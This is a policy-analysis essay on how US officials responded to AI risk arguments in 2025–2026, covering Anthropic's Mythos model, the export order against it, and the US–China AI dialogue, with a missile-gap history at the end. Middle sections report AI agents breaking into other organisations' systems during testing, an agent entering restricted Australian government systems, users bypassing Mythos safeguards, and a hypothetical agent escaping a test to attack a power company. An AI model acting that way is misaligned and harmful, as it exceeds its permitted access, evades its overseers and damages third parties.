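Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025, but by April 2026 he was worried himself. On a call that month with the heads of the largest AI companies, he warned that cyber attacks by new models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). By then advocates of restraint had briefed hundreds of politicians, researchers had rehearsed AI crises with policymakers, and Vance had read a well-known scenario about losing control of AI. But the call came soon after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

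### Briefing lawmakers

The most detailed account of advocates' meetings with legislators comes from Britain. In September 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, began briefing parliamentarians and asking them to support a public statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, reports having met more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (García Martínez, 2026) reports that over 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement by February 2026.

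The statement opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When ControlAI showed it to some MPs and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is some evidence that advocates do not always need to soften warnings about loss of control.

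García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party mattered less than personal background, such as training in computer science or an interest in environmental problems that also require countries to cooperate. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez has since raised practical next steps earlier in meetings. Research on fear appeals gives some support for this change.

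Some MPs went beyond signing a statement, which changes only a politician's public wording. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would have made a minister report on possible AI emergencies, including those caused by superintelligence. At least two of the sponsors were supporters of ControlAI's statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law.

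ControlAI has an interest in showing that its briefings work. Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada, but there was no comparison group of lawmakers it did not contact. Those who agreed to meet may already have been worried, and some politicians signed without a meeting. García Martínez acknowledges that outside events also helped.

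British results may not carry over to Washington either. García Martínez found that few parliamentary staff knew much about AI, and short briefings probably work best on people without settled opinions. A British MP also risks less by calling for a ban than an American official who believes her country is winning.

American briefings have tended to include both framings. Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025) describes a three-day course that 24 congressional staff attended at Stanford University in summer 2025. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, told them that America was in several AI races with China, over the best models, military use and adoption. He then warned against a "race to the bottom" that could end in misuse or loss of control, and recommended that the two countries look for common ground, as the superpowers did on arms control during the Cold War. Combining the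 two framings is a natural way to reach an audience worried about China. But Stanford did not report whether anyone left with a different view, and a staff member could easily have remembered only the races.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In a simulation, officials make a decision rather than listen to an argument. RAND has run a series called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an immediate crisis and a sign that AI may be about to transform the world. A player acting as national security adviser leads the discussion, and the committee recommends a response.

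Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours in them, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that one scenario, in which players faced a "robot insurgency", ran four times.

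At least one of these exercises produced recommendations that fit either framing, since an official could support all of them without slowing any American company. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) recommends better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, stronger biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence.

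Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew a stronger lesson from a different game they ran, *Intelligence Rising*, which explores possible AI futures. After reviewing 43 sessions, they concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Their review relied on the experience of the game's facilitators. The designers of any such game also decide how quickly AI improves and how easily it escapes control, so players may conclude that racing is dangerous only because the rules make it so. Sullivan's 2022 planning exercise, which assumed a race, had the opposite bias.

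These games may have prepared some officials to take a real crisis seriously. But none of the reporting discussed here mentions a game as a reason for the administration's decisions in 2026.

### Vance's objection to a pause

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which an American company automates AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the company loses control of its AI, which kills humanity. The following month Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read it and worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

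The scenario had clearly caught his attention, and he may have partly believed it, but it had not convinced him that stopping was possible. Bessent was more definite in September 2026, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes this remark and offers one of the three main replies to it.

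The first reply is that China has its own reasons to stop. According to the Center for American Progress, the two countries need a shared fear, not mutual trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese leaders may also think such a system would most likely come from an American laboratory rushing to satisfy its investors, and so have reason to ask what Washington is doing to prevent it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a mathematical analysis for RAND, similarly finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

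The invented example below shows why. It gives the value of each outcome to the United States, first if racing is safe and then if racing can cause a catastrophe worth −10. In the second case, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if one country races and 40 percent if both do.

| What the two countries do | Value to the US if racing is safe | Value to the US if racing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
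| Both pause | 6 | 6 |
| Only the US races | 10 | 4 |
| Both race | 4 | −1.6 |
| Only China races | 0 | −3 |

If racing is safe, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. If racing is dangerous, it does better by pausing as long as China pauses too, but pausing alone is still its worst choice. So Vance was right to ask what China would do. But if he believed the danger was large enough, he would have good reason to seek a joint pause and keep to it.

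Each government would therefore want proof that the other had stopped. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Training the most powerful models takes many advanced chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could monitor data centres and chips without reading any software. But developers keep finding ways to train models with fewer chips, and a government might hide a military facility. Inspectors would also have to catch cheating quickly, since a few months could be enough to overtake a rival.

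The remaining reply requires nothing from China. If America is ahead, it can use part of its lead for safety. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that China was about six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On that estimate, American companies could delay their best models by two months for testing and still be ahead. People who expect AI to speed up its own development would reply that a two-month delay now may set American companies back much further later. The argument also supports only a short delay, and it gives advocates of restraint a reason to back chip controls that lengthen the lead.

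By the time Bessent ruled out a pause, the administration had already held back American models without waiting for China. It did so because of a danger much easier to picture than the one in "AI 2027".

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to trusted partners. Three days later Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April, even though the government was fighting the company in court.

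| Official | What the official did or said | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Asked AI companies to work together on the danger | Attacks on local banks, hospitals and water plants |
| Scott Bessent | Pushed for faster action and some oversight | Threat to the financial system |
| Susie Wiles | Helped to reopen contact with Anthropic | Bessent's concerns about finance |
| Kevin Hassett, economic adviser | Proposed testing models before release, like drugs | Software vulnerabilities |
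| David Sacks, technology adviser | Remained sceptical of regulation | Companies can use the same tools for defence |

Vance's change is the clearest, because his Paris speech put his earlier attitude on record. Ramkumar and colleagues report that a White House briefing on the latest models contributed to his alarm. Wiles had not usually dealt with AI policy, so she may have formed a view rather than changed one. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive to Bessent's concerns, which suggests that a trusted colleague influenced her. Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI and his ally Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave, so part of the shift came from a change in who was making policy.

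None of these officials is reported to have been moved by the risk of extinction. Goldman (2026) observes in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration presented its new interest in testing as a response to immediate national security risks. Officials could therefore accept testing without giving up the race. Hassett said the aim was for American AI to both lead and be safe.

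Opponents soon pushed back, and on 21 May Trump postponed his planned order on AI at the last minute. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) reports that Bessent had privately expressed alarm at the slow progress even before this delay.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was weaker than the one he had postponed. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* finds one notable difference from a leaked draft. Companies could give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days instead of 90. Sharing was voluntary in both versions. CSIS concludes that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach, while *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) calls the resulting system an about-face. The administration had gone from dismantling Biden's oversight to setting up some of its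 own.

### The order against Anthropic

Ten days later the administration took much stronger action. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to say that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos and a related model, Fable. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Trump had agreed with Jassy's concerns before the administration acted, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

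Officials gave several reasons. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one accused Anthropic of knowingly releasing a model whose safeguards could fail. The White House also said Anthropic had earlier let a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had withdrawn the organisation's access without needing to be threatened. Anthropic said the government had approved Fable's release.

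Personal relations also seem to have mattered. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said of Anthropic, "It's like they just speak in different languages". Anthropic had warned about AI more loudly than its competitors, yet officials acted on a call from Jassy. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But officials had just shut down Anthropic's main products, which gave them a reason to blame the way the company dealt with them.

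The decision was quick and informal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's top export control official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. Commerce lifted the restrictions more than two weeks later. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to steps that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

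The order imposed restraint but drew on the idea of an AI race, since it used export controls and officials justified it partly by pointing to China. It also worked against the goal of making the world depend on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. The administration was therefore willing to hurt America's position in the race for global adoption when it believed a particular product was unsafe. The Center for American Progress describes the arrangements that followed as a secret, de facto licensing system, under which OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model. Chinese models that anyone can download were exempt.

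### AI agents that attacked other companies

Mythos was dangerous mainly because hackers could use it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had themselves broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents were much closer to what people who fear loss of control had predicted, so they tested whether such evidence could change officials' minds.

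It changed what people in the industry said. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international efforts to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman agreed that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", a marked change from his 2025 Senate testimony.

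The White House was mostly unmoved. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Vance found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that he compared their appeals to a Trojan horse. In late August, Bessent had discussed keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", a concern about misuse. The administration had already settled on its response when Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents.

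That response was an agreement with the companies. On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others accepted voluntary standards at the White House, including independent audits and safeguards to stop AI systems from hacking others, according to Slashdot's *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The safeguards against hacking suggest that the incidents influenced what the companies promised. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

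### What Trump said

Trump's public statements changed more than his policy. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that on 13 September he allowed that "we can put guardrails" but also blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he was much harsher. Boak quotes a post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. The Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

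Ten days later, before meeting Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On the day of the companies' agreement, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Claire Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

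The task force brought together administration officials who disagreed about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of anything that might slow development. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, said the group would work for 120 days under instructions not to hold up innovation and to keep America ahead while finding a safe path. He saw no disagreement about the main goal, that "we need to win".

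Trump sounded more open to restraint in November. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, Ross Douthat asked him about AI and about Republican losses in the midterm elections (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was willing to work with Democrats on them, according to the Chinese-language *Global Times* (环球时报, 2026), citing Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

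Someone who favours voluntary testing could consistently say both that he doesn't mind guardrails and that he opposes robust regulation. Trump's policy position in late November was roughly the same as in June, when he signed the voluntary review order.

### Which cause best fits the dates?

The timing suggests that arguments alone were not enough to move officials. Vance had read "AI 2027" by May 2025, but the administration kept removing obstacles for AI companies for the next eleven months, and in December it targeted state AI laws. The scenario may still have made him quicker to take the Mythos briefing seriously, but we would need to know how he would have reacted without reading it.

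The arrival of Mythos fits much better. Officials who had shown little interest in AI safety held meetings within days, and several proposed policies that they or their colleagues had opposed. They already understood the danger, since hackers had attacked banks and hospitals before, and the government could respond by testing models and repairing software. The July incidents were arguably more alarming but had less visible effect on the White House. A lasting response to them would have meant slowing American companies down, possibly by agreement with China, and Vance's objection applies to that.

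Public opinion could explain the softer tone in November. Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, told the *Global Times* that Trump's remarks came after the midterms, when Americans opposed data centres and wanted stronger regulation. But voters had been sceptical for months, and Trump made his harshest remarks seven weeks before the election, when he had most reason to please them. He may have taken the losses more seriously than the polls. Public opinion is a much weaker explanation for the moves in April and June, which officials justified with specific security concerns.

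Appeals from companies had mixed results. Executives helped stop the May order, and Jassy's call led to the export order within a day, but Trump rejected the requests for regulation from Amodei, Altman and Musk almost immediately. Jassy had reported a fault in one company's products, which the Commerce Department could address with a letter, while Amodei was asking the president to slow an industry that had produced a large share of the economic growth in his second term.

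## Which arguments for restraint have both governments accepted?

While Trump was rejecting calls to slow AI down, his Treasury secretary was arranging talks with China about AI's dangers. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed on a role for humans in military decisions. None of this limits what either country may build. The agreements show which arguments for restraint each government will endorse in public, but not whether those arguments changed any official's mind.

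### From Kissinger to Lima

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state who helped open relations with China in the 1970s, was an early advocate of such talks. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*, urging Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI in person. They cited the nuclear age as a precedent, since rivals who could destroy each other had found reasons for restraint, but acknowledged that private companies were leading AI development.

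Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November and agreed to start government talks on AI. An account from Fudan University traces the official dialogue to this meeting. Kissinger may have influenced the decision to hold talks, but scientists had also been warning about AI all year, and both governments wanted something to agree on.

The first talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Both sides acknowledged that AI brings serious risks as well as opportunities and needs some form of global governance, but they did not agree on the main problem. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls.

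MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. The Chinese complained about the chip controls to a US delegation co-led by Tarun Chhabra, a main architect of those controls.

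Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed a much narrower principle, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The underlying fear is of an accident in which a machine misreads a warning and starts a war that neither country wants.

Neither president had to give anything up. The Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in such decisions. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, and in their view the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the agreement the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the 2026 talks. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

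### The argument about non-state actors

The talks resumed in May 2026, a few weeks after Mythos alarmed the Treasury. During Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that American officials had criminals and terrorists in mind.

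Rivals can easily share this argument because neither government wants a criminal gang to break into its banks, and neither has to accuse the other of anything. The argument also leaves out the hackers each government suspects the other of employing.

China's confirmation five days later did not repeat it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, announced an intergovernmental dialogue but spoke only of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese experts were more specific. A text from Tsinghua CISS, the centre Fu Ying leads, warns that small groups or even individuals could gain biological capabilities once confined to state laboratories, and that governments could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation.

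Xi came closer to Bessent's argument in September. He told Trump that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Misuse" could refer equally to crime or to American cyber attacks on China.

### Two texts from one summit

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The dialogue was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Media Group's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side at the earlier talks in Geneva, but this time Bessent took a leading part. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he concentrated on creating a channel for communicating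 about incidents.

Trump gave little sign that an agreement was coming. On 22 September he rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Two days later he said that China shared his wish to leave the technology alone, Political Wire reported. Xi urged safeguards the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

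The governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. Their sentences on AI differ by only a few words, so officials probably drafted them together.

| | White House | Chinese State Council, in English |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
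| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the two sides had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese accounts do not confirm this. The list of eight outcomes in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

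The difference probably has no practical effect, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But someone who read only the American text could think the governments had set up a channel about machines far more capable than humans. That would have brought them much closer to the view of people who fear losing control of AI. The episode is also a reason to be cautious when American officials report that Xi has agreed to something.

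Neither text explains why the countries need a dialogue or a channel. These sentences don't mention criminals, accidents or human control, so the arguments have to come from what officials said elsewhere. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as only a page long and light on details. AI was seventh on the statement's list.

On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo that the agreement followed the American approach. China had favoured broad cooperation among many countries, including on ethical principles, while the United States preferred a limited focus on safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the Americans. He did not say that China's position had changed, so Beijing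 had accepted a narrow arrangement without publicly giving up its broader one.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. China had not listed these subjects in its public summary.

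Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on the value of minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

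Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. Xinhua may have left out something the presidents agreed on, or Bessent may have read a specific promise into Xi's general remark about human control.

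Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. He first applied it to any military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a person to take part before a missile defence system fired at an incoming rocket, while the last could let a drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the presidents used in Lima. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

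### Talking from the lead

Bessent said in May that the talks were possible only because America was ahead. He added that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the protocol and "roll those out to the world". Someone who sees AI as a race could therefore see the talks as a way to spread American standards.

Bessent's argument answers an objection that Trump had raised. In May, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". That objection is much weaker if the talks depend on America's lead and do nothing to reduce it. But Trump was still resisting guardrails when he agreed to the dialogue in September, so he may have accepted it because it included none, rather than because Bessent's argument persuaded him.

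The argument's effect on other Americans is even less clear, because the dialogue did not need a vote in Congress and some supporters of a tough China policy had their own reasons to accept it. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants tighter export controls but has written that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, was warier of the wider relationship. It wanted Washington to define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion, not just continued meetings between leaders.

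According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators and state media told the opposite story, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each public could therefore hear that the other side had entered talks out of weakness. This may help both governments defend the talks at home, but it could make a later concession harder to explain.

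### What the accepted arguments have in common

Some of these arguments have much better support in the record than others.

| Argument | American endorsement | Chinese endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| A machine should not decide to use nuclear weapons | Biden, November 2024 | Xi, November 2024 |
| Criminals or terrorists could misuse powerful models | Bessent, May 2026 | Xi on misuse in general, September 2026 |
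| One country could misread an AI incident in the other | Bessent, November 2026 | Agreed to the channel without giving this reason |
| Humans should keep control of AI | Bessent, November 2026 | Xi, September and November 2026 |
| Humans should take part in military decisions | Bessent, November 2026 | None in Xinhua's account of the meeting |

Most of the arguments both governments have accepted concern a fairly narrow danger. The danger they describe comes from an accident or a third party, so neither government has to admit fault. None of the arguments requires either country to give up any of its strength in AI.

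The statement that humans should keep control of AI is the main exception, because it could cover anything from a faulty weapon to the end of humanity. It is also the closest either government has come to endorsing the fear of losing control. But neither has said what it would have to do to keep control, so the statement commits them to as little as the others do.

Whether the two governments accept an argument for restraint seems to depend more on what they would have to give up than on who is to blame for the danger. If keeping dangerous AI from criminals were their overriding aim, they would have good reason to restrict models that anyone can download. But almost all of China's models are of this kind, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its companies. The Trump administration encourages open models too.

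Americans have been just as unwilling to help China defend itself. Chinese institutions could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, leaving fewer for criminals to exploit. But Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and the analyst Paul Triolo calls the idea of Chinese access "politically radioactive" in the United States. Both governments can agree that criminals are a threat and still reject a remedy that might help their rival.

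### What they have not accepted

Both governments at first rejected deliberate limits on AI development. Trump dismissed Amodei's September call for a slower pace, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called it fearmongering that would help America. A few days later, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

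Several other proposals remain outside what the two governments have announced:

- **Limits on capability.** McGuire has suggested agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI.
- **Compulsory testing.** Bessent spoke of exchanging testing methods, which would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed.
- **Red lines.** Triolo wants the governments to define forbidden conduct in areas such as cyber operations, biological security and the theft of models.
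- **Global rules.** China wants the United Nations to take the lead, while Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The United States did not relax its chip controls either. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

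### How would the incident channel work?

The governments have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that unless the governments agree on the last two points, one country could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

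Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. A quick call from US officials might stop Chinese leaders from retaliating against what looks like an attack by the US military. But the AI company would first have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An official would have to decide that the break-in was serious enough to report to a rival, knowing that the report would embarrass the company and might reveal what its models can do. Chinese officials would then have to believe the explanation.

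Even the early steps can take months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. Information Age reported that the government did not learn of it until September, even though Australia is a close American ally.

### Cheap words or a first step?

A sceptic can argue that the two governments have promised only what they already intended to do, in terms too vague for anyone to prove a breach. MacCarthy and Schonander's account of the Lima statement supports the claim about intentions, although they regard such statements as a useful model. The shifting descriptions of the Shenzhen agreement support the claim about vagueness. Even if the governments settled on one description, an outsider could not easily check whether a human had approved a strike.

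Supporters of modest agreements reply that rivals have often started with these before reaching serious ones. LaRoche points to Washington and Moscow, which set up their crisis hotline in 1963, years before they agreed to limit their missiles. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise think Washington and Beijing might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releasing models, but only after regular exchanges between experts have built some trust. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit's working groups could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

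The hotline is one case of a modest start leading to more, but the Geneva talks also started modestly and lapsed after one round. A better sign of progress would be a government using the new channel to report a failure by one of its own companies before the other side discovered it. Unlike any of the statements so far, such a report would give the rival useful information and cause the reporting country some embarrassment.

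## How did race framings win in earlier technology contests?

In 1961 American intelligence agencies concluded that the "missile gap", a feared Soviet lead in missiles, did not exist. The supposed gap had featured in a presidential election and helped to justify a large nuclear build-up. In 1983 the Pentagon used a similar argument about Japanese computers to win money for AI research. Declassified files and interviews now show much of what officials privately thought in both cases.

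### Sputnik and the Gaither report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Dwight Eisenhower had expected a Soviet satellite for years. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, quotes Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that the president cared mainly about what the launch revealed about Soviet missiles.

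A month later a panel chaired by H. Rowan Gaither gave the National Security Council a secret report, the Security Resources Panel's *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces the study to a more modest request the council made in April 1957, six months before Sputnik, for research on civil defence and a federal shelter programme. But the panel's first concern was that the Soviet Union might destroy America's bombers on the ground in 1959 or 1960, before the United States had many ICBMs of its own. Some strategists had warned of this before Sputnik, but the warning was much easier to believe once a Soviet satellite was in orbit. The panel's main recommendations soon appeared in *The Washington Post*.

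### Where the numbers came from

In November 1957 the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the 500 figure to an earlier mistake.

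In the mid-1950s, Air Force analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have 500 long-range bombers. They assumed that a Moscow factory was building the planes in batches of ten. CIA economists studied the numbers on the planes' tails and found some ending in 20 to 24 and others in 30 to 34, but none in 25 to 29. The factory was apparently building only five at a time. After Sputnik, the agencies dropped the bomber forecast but kept the assumption behind it, that Moscow wanted enough weapons to hit a long list of American targets. In Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts essentially reused their forecast of 500 bombers as a forecast of 500 ICBMs.

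By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the agency was missing or hiding others. Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Lanphier argued that the Soviets could not deploy the hundreds of missiles the CIA forecast after only six tests, since his own company needed about 20 to consider a missile reliable. He was right that the forecast was inconsistent with the test count, but the error was in the forecast. Investigators found no missing tests, and over the following months the CIA reluctantly concluded that its estimate was too high.

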